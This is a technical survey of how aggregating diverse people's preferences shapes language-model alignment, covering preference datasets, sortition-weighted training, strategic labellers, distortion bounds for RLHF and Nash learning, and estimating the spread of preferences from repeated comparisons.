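PRISM was an early attempt to record who gave each judgment. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and then held six conversations with language models: two on anything they liked, two on their values and two on something controversial. They rated up to four responses to each opening message on a sliding scale. The researchers instructed the models to stay under 50 words, partly to reduce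 fatigue. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or £10.50 per person.

The UK and US samples had 300 people each, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. The combined sample still skews white, Western and educated, and includes only English speakers.

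PRISM also tested how a panel's size and composition affect its choice of model. Random groups of 10 to 100 people picked the model with the highest average rating, and the researchers checked how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. In the US sample, a group of 100 men tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. A group of 100 white participants did slightly better for the US sample as a whole than a representative group of the same size, but worse for non-white people, which shows how an average can hide a loss to a minority. Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite at most 45% of the time.

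In Community Alignment, collected by Zhang and colleagues, the median annotator held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Its 3,603 annotators were hired through a data-labelling platform and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choices in writing for 44% of all comparisons. Only 2,215 annotators belong to the subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, and these subsets are not balanced on education or region.

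OpenAI used public judgments to check its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people, a third of them in the United States, ranked responses in much the same way as for the CoVal dataset and explained their choices. OpenAI generated three of the four responses to each prompt to cover a realistic range of opinion, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

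OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by these disagreements and rejected or postponed others. It lists the small sample, the preselected prompts and the requirement to read English among the limitations, and it did not ask participants to approve the final proposals. It also focused on preferences the crowd shared, so the 80% average doesn't show whether some groups disagreed with the policy much more often. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

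| Collection | People | Answers per person | Worth per person if ρ = 0.2 | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 19 comparisons (median) | 4.1 | English speakers only; skews white, Western and educated |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | 67 comparisons (median) | 4.7 | Only 2,215 in balanced subsets |
| OpenAI's public input | about 1,000 in 19 countries | 5–20 rankings | 2.8–4.2 | English readers only; prompts chosen by OpenAI |

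The correlation of 0.2 is an illustration, and the true figure surely varies between topics. The median Community Alignment annotator gave 3.5 times as many comparisons as the median PRISM participant, but if the correlation is about right, they added only about 14% more information about the population average. The extra comparisons are more useful for learning about individuals, which was one of Zhang and colleagues' aims.

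In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants two years later and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred a model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences to the generic model it started from. They liked a version personalised with their own earlier ratings only marginally better than the pooled model. That could mean that people want similar things, or that a couple of dozen old judgments aren't enough to show what any one person wants. The pooled model can also adapt to people indirectly, since what someone asks about is a clue to what they want.

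### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

Reweighting everyone and training only on a representative panel are both ways to correct a skewed pool. Sana, Wu and Wells compare the two in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, using a method they call DemPO. Sortition means choosing a citizens' assembly by lottery, subject to quotas. They took the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable comparisons and set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas within 10% had 145 members.

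Many different panels satisfy the quotas, so the method needs a fair way to choose among them. It uses an algorithm called LEXIMIN, which designs the lottery to make the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. This protects people with rare combinations of attributes from being shut out. The "Hard Panel" version draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The "Soft Panel" version keeps everyone and weights each person by their chance πᵢ of selection. Both divide by the number of comparisons a person gave, so that prolific labellers don't dominate. If Lᵢ is person i's average penalty and k the size of the panel, then averaging over all the panels the lottery might draw gives

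$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\text{panel}} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i L_i,$$

because person i appears in a fraction πᵢ of the draws. The right-hand side is exactly the Soft Panel objective. In expectation, the two versions aim at the same target.

Sana and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. To test the trained models, they generated 40 questions for each of the 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had produced for *Collective Constitutional AI*, then had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers.

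| Training data | People | Comparisons | How often it beat the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | – |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% |

The Hard Panel also beat a model trained on PRISM's representative US subset of 230 people in 57.6% of comparisons. It did better than everything else in the experiment with a tenth of the data.

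The Hard Panel's lead over the Soft Panel is oddly large, since the two objectives are equal on average and better representation therefore can't explain it. The lead may be luck, because the researchers drew and trained on only one panel. It may also come from repetition. Every model trained for the same number of steps, which meant two passes through the full pool but about 20 through the panel's smaller dataset, so the panel model moved further from its starting point. Training the Hard Panel and US-subset models for fewer steps narrowed the gaps only modestly and left the order unchanged. This makes repetition a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out luck. Training on several independently drawn panels would help test whether luck explains the lead.

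The Soft Panel's two-point gain is the safer estimate of what reweighting achieves, but it combines the effects of two changes, because the unweighted baseline also gives prolific labellers more influence. A developer who already has the data can reweight it at little cost and keep everyone. If the data has yet to be collected, the developer can use quotas to spend the money on people who would otherwise need large weights.

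### What quotas can miss

The panel matched Americans on seven attributes, but only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US study, and 27 came from the UK. Using the panel to represent Americans assumes that a British Christian of the right age and education can stand in for an American one. If nationality shapes opinions in ways that the seven attributes don't capture, the panel represents Americans less well than the match suggests.

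Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this objection about Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*, arguing that "Malaysian users" do not share a single preference. They cite a 2024 youth survey in which 49% supported privileges for Malays and indigenous groups and 48% favoured equal treatment. Ethnicity clearly mattered, since 73% of young Malays supported the privileges, but more than a quarter did not.

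Their own experiment is weaker evidence. Twenty Malaysians marked responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging the three responses to each prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judgment had independently had a 65% chance of being an acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support. The result shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but it doesn't show that cultural differences are the reason.

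The nationally representative surveys by Zhang and colleagues provide better support. In all five countries, people differed widely in whether they preferred secular or traditional responses, and in how much weight they gave to self-expression relative to security. A quota for Brazilians therefore guarantees Brazilian labellers but not any particular mix of these values. Quotas on one attribute at a time also don't control combinations of attributes, so a panel can have the right number of young people and the right number of religious people without including anyone who is both.

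Quotas can be defended as a guard against a narrow pool of annotators, since they were never meant to measure opinion. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank recommend them for this purpose, along with recruiting through several channels, recording annotators' backgrounds and publishing each annotator's answers so that disagreement within groups stays visible. Sana and colleagues themselves call quotas "imperfect proxies for values". The PRISM experiments show that leaving a group out tends to hurt that group.

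That supports using quotas, but not relying on them. Weights and quotas remove only the part of a bias that the chosen attributes predict. If religious people in every age group are less likely to sign up for crowdwork, balancing by age still leaves the panel too secular, and collecting more data from the same source won't correct this. Drawing people at random within each quota would represent unmeasured opinions in roughly the right proportions, but only among people willing to take part.

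### Labellers who want to steer the result

Even a balanced panel can produce misleading results if its members answer strategically. Suppose Ana cares only about how detailed a response is and Ben only about how warm it is. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. A has the higher total utility, 1 against 0.75, so a method that maximizes the total picks it when both people are honest. But if Ana answers as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, her answers cancel Ben's preference for warmth. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the method picks B. Ana's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

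In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method strategyproof if no labeller can ever get a policy that is better for them by answering as if they had different preferences. They prove that two existing methods for learning from diverse labellers are not strategyproof, and that with one of them a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, make the final policy almost arbitrarily bad.

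Requiring strategyproofness can also greatly reduce average utility. With n labellers, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/n of the best possible average. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. A method that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one labeller, whose favourite may be worthless to the other n − 1, or always choose between the same two options, both of which may be bad for everyone.

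To get round this, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and accept a small incentive to lie. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of D known features of a response, and that a policy can adjust each feature independently. Their method estimates each labeller's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the data. Exaggerating a weight has little effect on the median. If five people's weights on warmth are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median stays at 3 even if the person with a weight of 5 claims 50.

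With high probability, labeller i can then gain no more from lying than a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{D+\log(n/\delta)}{t}},$$

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The coverage factor κᵢ is large when some feature that a policy could change barely varies in the comparisons that person i saw. The guarantee therefore needs each labeller to make many comparisons, spread across everything the model might do. Someone with fewer than D comparisons must leave some combination of features completely untested, and without extra regularization κᵢ is then infinite.

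If D = 100, which is modest for a language model, and we ignore κᵢ, the logarithm and the constant, the bound is about 6 for the average Chatbot Arena voter in early 2024, 2.3 for the median PRISM participant and 1.2 for the median Community Alignment annotator. If utility ranges from 0 to 1, a bound above 1 is uninformative. Lowering it to 0.1 would take 10,000 judgments from each person.

Recruiting more labellers doesn't help here, although it is the best way to get a precise average. The bound on how far the policy falls short of the best average utility has one term that shrinks like √(D/n) and another that grows like n√(D/t), where n is the number of labellers and t is the number of judgments each one gives. If the number of labellers doubled, each would have to give four times as many judgments to keep the second term constant.

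These are upper bounds on worst cases, so missing them doesn't mean that anyone is cheating or would benefit from it. In a pooled fit with a cap, a person with two votes can't do much damage. The more practical danger is one person with many accounts, or a group acting together. Strategyproofness doesn't cover these cases because its definition applies only to one labeller changing their own answers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* cites an attack in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking. Per-person weights offer no protection when the platform can't tell people apart. Proposed defences against that attack include authentication and limits on voting speed.

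## What one comparison per person can reveal

Suppose every labeller answers a single question, and all of them compare the same two responses. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β is 5. Sixty percent of people prefer response A by 0.4, and the other 40% prefer response B by 0.8. B is better on average by 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.08. But A wins most of the comparisons:

$$0.6\,\sigma(5\times 0.4) + 0.4\,\sigma(-5\times 0.8) \approx 0.6\times 0.881 + 0.4\times 0.018 \approx 0.536.$$

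Someone with no preference picks A half the time. A preference of 0.4 moves that probability by 38 percentage points, but a preference twice as strong moves it by only 48, because the probability can't go beyond 0 or 100%. The 60% who prefer A therefore add 22.8 points to its win rate, and the 40% who prefer B twice as strongly take away 19.3. The win rate averages a curved function of people's utility differences, while average utility depends on the differences themselves. As Aiyer and Shao point out, the two measures can favour different responses.

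More labellers make the error more certain. With 100 labellers, B still comes out ahead by luck about one time in five, but with a million, A practically always wins. A cleverer analysis wouldn't help either, because the data contain only one number, the win rate. If everyone preferred A by 0.029, the win rate would also be 53.6%, and A would be the better response.

Less consistent labellers, with β below about 3.3, would give the right answer, B, because more of their choices would fall in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight. At β = 2, for example, A wins only 48% of comparisons.

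### How much utility any method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of damage across all possible populations. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited labellers, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means people could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

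With one comparison per person and many possible responses, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is 1.08 for β = 1, about 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. For large β it is close to β/2.

The proof constructs a population whose votes carry no information about which response is best. There are 101 responses, one of which is special, and β is 5. About 20% of people value the special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The group sizes are balanced so that the special response wins exactly half of its comparisons with any other. The ordinary responses also tie with each other, so every vote is equally likely to go either way, whichever response is special. For at least one choice of the special response, any method will therefore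 pick it with probability at most 1 in 101. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, so a method that misses it gets about 2.5 times less utility.

The formula is the ratio of two slopes. When β is 5 and someone is nearly indifferent, an extra 0.01 of utility changes their choice probability by 1.25 percentage points. Over the whole range from indifference to the strongest possible preference, the average change is 0.49 points. A mild preference can therefore produce 2.5 times as many votes per unit of utility as the strongest one.

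Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, at which a person comparing their favourite and least favourite responses picks the least favourite 1% of the time. The bound is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. It is better than in the classic theory of voting, which assumes people never make mistakes and where the unavoidable distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of options, even for methods that may choose at random.

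The improvement depends on people sometimes voting for the option they like less. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they do this less often when they care more, so their votes carry some information about how strongly they feel. Clayton and colleagues' repeated survey questions cast some doubt on this, because reliability barely changed with how much the options differed. If people made these mistakes equally often regardless of how strongly they felt, their votes would show only how many people prefer each option, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

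### Why standard training follows the Borda count

In the three-response example of limited attention, the Bradley–Terry fit ranked responses by their total wins. That holds generally, and it makes standard reward modelling a version of a voting rule from the 18th century. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let r be the fitted score and z a random alternative. At the best fit, every response y satisfies

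$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

The left side is the share of comparisons that y wins, and the right side is the share that the fitted scores predict. If the prediction were too low, raising r(y) would reduce the training loss, so the fit would not be the best possible. The right side rises with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda count also has the higher score.

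*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for direct preference optimization. Both proofs assume unlimited data and a model that can score each response independently. Real reward models share parameters across responses, so they follow the Borda count only roughly.

The Borda count depends on which alternatives labellers see. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this problem with two equally large groups and three responses, here named P, Q and R. The utilities have a wider range than before, and β is 1.

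| Response | Utility for one half | Utility for the other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Q | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Q has the highest average and narrowly beats P in direct comparisons, with 50.2% of the votes. Against R, P wins 57.5% of the time and Q only 52.0%. Suppose P and Q appear equally often in the data. If R makes up 2% of the sampled responses, Q has the higher Borda count, 50.14% against 50.05%. If R makes up 4%, P leads, 50.20% to 50.18%. The ranking changes even though people's preferences are the same in both cases and R loses to both P and Q. The margins are tiny, but with unlimited data the fit reflects them, and reinforcement learning can turn a small gap in scores into a large shift in behaviour.

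A language model can easily change such shares by accident. If it phrases the same answer in several ways, that answer appears more often among the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that near-duplicates can also shift the scores of other responses.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling matters for real opinions. They estimated the utilities of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, then varied how often each answer option would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough to change the ranking. The ranking was stable for most questions, but the analysis treats each political group as having a single set of utilities, which hides the disagreement within it.

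The Borda count also tends to favour compromises. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of people love long summaries, a third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones 1.0, yet medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either. Critics see this as a bias towards blandness. It is an error only if the aim is the highest average utility, and someone who wants a response that no group strongly objects to might consider it an advantage.

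### Standard RLHF against Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies instead of giving each response a single score. Each policy's goal is to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes this method as a way to handle cyclic majorities, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of scores can represent.

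Nash learning doesn't solve the opening example. A wins 53.6% of the votes there, so the Nash policy always gives A, just as standard training would. Its advantage is a better guarantee. Write U(x) for the average utility of x and ℓ for (σ(β) − ½)/β, the slope across the whole range. Gölz and colleagues show that

$$P(x \text{ over } y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}U(x) - \ell\, U(y)\right).$$

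Let x come from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. The best policy's utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of the Nash policy. This factor equals the lower bound for all methods, so no method has a better worst case with one comparison per person.

| Setting | Distortion of standard RLHF | Distortion of Nash learning |
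|---|---|---|
| Free to move away from the starting model, β = 5 | between 3.5 and 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Free to move, large β | at least about β, at most on the order of β² | about β/2 |
| Must stay near the starting model, large β | can grow exponentially with β | about β/2 |
| Must stay near, and some pairs appear together unusually often | no limit | about β/2 |

The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve a response that the trained model can't use. Suppose β is 5. A minority of 6.3% value response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0. The other 93.7% value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. Response c has the highest average utility, but the starting model almost never produces it, and training has to stay close to that model. That leaves a, with an average utility of 0.19, and b, with 0.06. People prefer a to b 69% of the time. But if nearly all the comparisons in the data are against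 c, b gets the higher score, because it beats c 6.9% of the time and a only 4.8%. Standard RLHF then trains the model to give b, which has a third of a's average utility. In the version of this example with β = 10, the loss is a factor of about 220.

The worst failures of standard RLHF require comparison data very unlike what the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly it can do when the compared responses come from the starting model, which is a common way to collect them. They are more worried about Chatbot Arena, which fits the same statistical model as RLHF to its votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

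Nash learning also has drawbacks. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it intrinsically more pessimistic than reward-based training, because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent, and questions whether that is the right aim for a generative model. Nash learning's guarantee covers only the population as a whole, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes, and a particular group can do much worse.

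Typical losses may be far smaller than these worst cases. Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on simulated labels from three equally common types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. For direct preference optimization, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Preferences about length are very simple, so this is weak evidence about disagreements over values, but it suggests that a pooled model usually ranks pairs correctly.

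### When one comparison per person is enough

The negative results place no restrictions on people's utilities. Ge and colleagues get a positive result by assuming, like Kleine Buening and colleagues, that utility is a weighted sum of D features, written θ·φ. An embedding turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the features φ, and θ is the person's list of weights. Research on voting under this assumption is called linear social choice, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is an instance of it whenever utilities have this form.

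Let θ̄ be the average of everyone's weights. The average utility of a response is then θ̄·φ, so the D numbers in θ̄ are enough to rank all responses to all prompts, including ones nobody has judged.

A comparison involves two responses whose embeddings differ by q. In the simplest version people never slip, so they pick the first response whenever θ·q is positive. Ge and colleagues make two further assumptions. Every person's θ has length 1, and the designer can find a prompt and two responses for any direction of q. The designer draws these directions uniformly at random, asks each person one question, and writes down q (scaled to length 1) if the person picks the first response and zero if not. With y = 1 for the first response and y = 0 for the second,

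$$\mathbb{E}[y\,q] = c_D\,\bar\theta, \qquad c_D = \frac{\Gamma(D/2)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((D+1)/2)} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi D}},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

The proof relies on symmetry. Any question q has a part parallel to a person's θ and a part perpendicular to it. Its mirror image has the same parallel part and the opposite perpendicular part. The person gives both questions the same answer, and both are equally likely to come up, so the perpendicular parts cancel on average, leaving a multiple of θ. That multiple, c_D, is the same for everyone, because rotating one person's θ onto another's leaves the uniform distribution of questions unchanged. Averaging over people gives c_D θ̄, and dividing by c_D gives θ̄, without needing two answers from any one person.

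A version of the opening example shows where the information about intensity comes from. Suppose the embedding has two numbers. A exceeds B by 1 on the first, and the two are equal on the second, which measures warmth. The weights are about (0.40, 0.92) for the 60% and (−0.80, 0.60) for the 40%. Both weight vectors have length 1, and people's preferences between A and B are 0.4 and −0.8 as before. Asked only about A and B, 60% of people pick A. But the 60% would switch to B if B were warmer by more than 0.44, whereas the 40% would switch to A only if A were warmer by more than 1.33. The amount of another quality needed to change people's choices shows how strong their preferences were. Questions in every direction include all such trades, and the estimate of θ̄ is (−0.08, 0.79), which correctly puts B ahead by 0.08.

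Ge and colleagues prove that on the order of D/ε² people are enough to estimate θ̄ to within ε. Their estimator's typical error is at most √(πD/n), so if D = 100, about 31,000 people are enough for an error of 0.1. Text embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, and with D = 4,000 the same bound gives about 1.3 million people.

The appendix extends the result to people whose answers are partly random, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A question and its mirror image have the same θ·q, so people pick the first response with the same probability in both, and the sideways parts still cancel. Everyone's θ must still have length 1. The questions must now all be equal in length, as well as random in direction, because people answer more consistently when the gap between the two responses is larger.

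The noise greatly increases the number of people the method needs. In 100 dimensions, a random question mostly concerns things that a given person doesn't care about, so the typical gap in utility is only 0.1. With β = 5, c_D falls from 0.040 to about 0.012, and reaching an error of 0.1 takes around 360,000 people. For large D with β fixed, the number of people needed grows in proportion to D² instead of D.

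### Why both results can be true

If people never make mistakes, doubling all of someone's weights doubles their utilities without changing any of their answers. No choice of questions can reveal the difference, so Ge and colleagues have to assume that everyone's weights have the same length. Without that assumption, the opening reversal can return. Suppose the two groups have exactly opposite weights, with a length of 0.4 for the 60% and 0.8 for the 40%. If nobody makes mistakes, the estimator counts every person equally and favours A. In two dimensions, it still favours A under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5.

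Equal lengths alone are not enough. Suppose each response in the population with 101 responses has its own dimension. The minority's weights are 1 for the special response and 0 elsewhere, while the majority's are 0 for the special response and 0.1 for each of the other 100. Both lists have length 1 and all utilities are linear, yet every vote between two of these responses is still a coin toss. The designer could get around this by asking about a response that isn't on the list. If a new response combined a little of all 100 ordinary ones, with a total length of 1, the majority would choose it over a neutral response 99% of the time. But Gölz and colleagues' labellers can compare only the responses on the list, so the designer can't ask them about the new one.

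Assuming that everyone's weights are equally long is not very realistic, because someone who relies on a model for medical advice has more at stake than someone who is passing the time. The assumption is easier to defend as a rule of fairness, which gives each person the same total amount of concern to spread over different qualities. The average that the method finds then means something different from the average utility in Gölz and colleagues' theorem, where one person may care more than another.

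The Bradley–Terry version also assumes that everyone has the same sensitivity, β. We don't need to know its value, since a wrong one only rescales θ̄ and doesn't change the ranking of responses. Differences in sensitivity between people are more serious, because when most questions are close calls, a person with six times the sensitivity gets nearly six times the weight. Sensitivity varied by a factor of six in the data on rotated bars that Xing analysed.

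Close calls have one advantage, which is that they fall where the Bradley–Terry curve is almost straight, so people with longer weights gain influence almost in proportion to how much they care. In 100 dimensions with β = 5, the estimator correctly favours B in the example with lengths of 0.4 and 0.8. But it does so only by relying on very weak preferences, which habits and inattention can easily outweigh.

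Being able to ask in any direction is harder to achieve, because a random direction among thousands of dimensions may not correspond to any difference between two sensible texts. Ge and colleagues describe their positive results as a theoretical ceiling, with generating suitable responses left as an engineering problem, and they list learning from restricted questions as an open problem. Existing datasets are further from the ideal because their pairs come from whatever the models wrote. Weighting can correct for directions that came up too rarely, but not for those that never came up.

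A smaller embedding would make the task easier. With a dozen qualities such as warmth, detail and caution, a designer could plausibly write responses that trade any of them against the others. If people always chose the response they preferred, fewer than 4,000 people would be enough for an error of 0.1. But anything people care about beyond those 12 qualities would be missing from their utilities, and the linear model would be less believable. At the other extreme, giving every response its own dimension makes any utilities linear, but then D is the number of responses and the model can't predict utilities for new ones.

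Even when all the assumptions hold, one comparison per person identifies the average but not how widely people differ around it. Without those assumptions, it may not identify the average either. Aiyer and Shao prove that if nothing links the utilities of different people, tasks or models, ranking models by average utility requires the same person to repeat the same comparison. The number of repetitions needed grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models.

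## What a second comparison from the same person adds

Suppose people in two towns judge responses only by how religious and how detailed the responses are. In one town, half the people have preference weights (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), so they disagree about whether responses should be religious and don't care about detail. In the other, half have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1), so they disagree about whether responses should be detailed and don't care about religion.

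Everyone answers two questions. In one, they compare a response that is more religious and more detailed with one that is less religious and less detailed, a difference of (1, 1). In the other, they compare a response that is more religious but less detailed with one that is less religious but more detailed, a difference of (1, −1).

| Town | Weights | Choice when the difference is (1, 1) | Choice when the difference is (1, −1) |
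|---|---|---|---|
| Split over religion | (1, 0) | more religious | more religious |
| Split over religion | (−1, 0) | less religious | less religious |
| Split over detail | (0, 1) | more religious | less religious |
| Split over detail | (0, −1) | less religious | more religious |

Both questions split both towns 50–50. So would any other question, because everyone in either town has a counterpart with the opposite weights. If a million people each answered only once, an analyst still could not tell which town they lived in. But in the town split over religion, each person picks the more religious response both times or neither time, while in the other town each person picks it exactly once. An analyst who knows which answers came from the same person can therefore tell the towns apart almost at once. Careless answers weaken this contrast but don't remove it. If people slip on 15% of choices,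 about 75% of people in the town split over religion give matching answers, compared with about 25% in the other.

Every response has an average utility of zero in both towns, so average utility gives no reason to choose one over another. But a developer who could offer two responses would want a religious one and a secular one in the first town, and a long one and a short one in the second.

Ge and colleagues illustrate the same point with less extreme numbers. Of the people who compare two pairs of responses, 40% pick the first response both times, 31% pick the second both times, and the rest pick one of each. An analyst who doesn't know which votes came from the same person sees only that the first response won 53% of the votes in one comparison and 56% in the other. Those totals are consistent with anywhere from 9% to 53% of people picking the first response both times.

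### From pairs of answers to the whole distribution

The average of everyone's weights, θ̄, is the first moment of the population. The second moment is a table with one row and one column for each of the D features:

$$M_2 = \mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^\top].$$

The diagonal of M₂ measures how strongly people care about each feature, in either direction. The other entries show whether people who want more of one feature also want more of another. For a response with features φ, the variance of utility across people is φᵀM₂φ − (θ̄·φ)². In both towns θ̄ is zero, but the diagonal of M₂ is (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other.

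Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person cannot identify the second moment, using a pair of populations much like these towns. They also prove that r comparisons per person identify the first r moments. The estimator extends their method for the average. There, a person's answer y (1 or 0) times a random question q had the expected value c_D θ. Two independent random questions to the same person therefore give

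$$\mathbb{E}[y_1y_2\,q_1q_2^\top] = c_D^2\,\theta\theta^\top,$$

and averaging over people and dividing by c_D² gives M₂. If the two answers came from different people, the same calculation would give only θ̄θ̄ᵀ, which contains nothing beyond the average.

Ge and colleagues show that two answers from each person are enough to determine every moment of the distribution of preferences, and so the whole distribution. One might expect higher moments to need more answers from each person, with three for the third moment, four for the fourth, and so on.

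The proof starts from the fact that single answers reveal nothing about quantities that are the same for people with opposite weights, such as θ₁², the square of the weight on the first feature. Adding two such people to a population adds one vote for each side of any question, whatever their weights are. Single answers do reveal the average of quantities that change sign between opposite people, such as θ₁ or θ₁³. Ge and colleagues recover these odd parts of the distribution with spherical harmonics, which are wave-like patterns on a sphere. For each odd pattern f, there is a constant μ such that one person's answer to a random question q, multiplied by f(q)/μ, equals f(θ) on average.

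The even moments come from multiplying estimates from two answers. For example, θ₁² is θ₁ times θ₁, and θ₁⁴ is θ₁ times θ₁³. One answer gives an unbiased estimate of θ₁ and a second answer from the same person gives an unbiased estimate of θ₁³, so their product is an unbiased estimate of θ₁⁴. Every even moment splits into two odd factors in this way, so a third answer is never necessary. Because everyone's weights have length 1, the moments together determine the distribution.

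The theorem also holds for people whose answers are random and follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as their errors on the two questions are independent. It also requires the same demanding assumptions as the result for averages, including questions in every direction.

If we know the spread of utilities, we can aim for something other than the highest average. Ge and colleagues consider average utility minus α times the standard deviation. With α = 0.5, a response with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.40. It beats a response with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which scores 0.30. They also consider Nash welfare, the average logarithm of utility, which penalises very low utilities heavily. If utilities lie between 0.1 and 1, two moments determine Nash welfare to within about 0.19, and four moments to within about 0.03.

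Both aims require comparing people's utility levels, which we can't infer from their choices. Adding 0.3 to all of Ana's utilities changes none of her choices, but it changes how unequal she and Ben are. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities ranks responses the same way whatever these hidden levels are. This rules out Nash welfare. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem because their linear model uses the embedding to set everyone's level. Claims about inequality then depend on where the embedding happens to put zero. Claims about how much people disagree over a pair of responses are safer, because they involve only differences in utility.

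### What the guarantees cost

To estimate the moment of order r to within ε from r questions per person, Ge and colleagues' guarantee asks for a number of people of order

$$\frac{(2\pi)^r\, r\, D^{\lceil r/2\rceil}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where ⌈r/2⌉ is r/2 rounded up. With only two questions per person, the order rises to

$$\frac{r\,(D+1)^{3r+2}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Both expressions leave out a constant and a logarithm. With ten features, they come to the following.

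| Order of the moment | People with r questions each, times ε² | People with two questions each, times ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 790 | 430 million |
| 3 | 74,000 | 860 billion |
| 4 | 620,000 | 1.5 quadrillion |

Estimating the fourth moment with an error of 0.1 therefore requires about 62 million people who answer four questions each, or 150 quadrillion who answer two. Two more short questions take each person very little effort, so a developer who wanted the fourth moment should ask all four.

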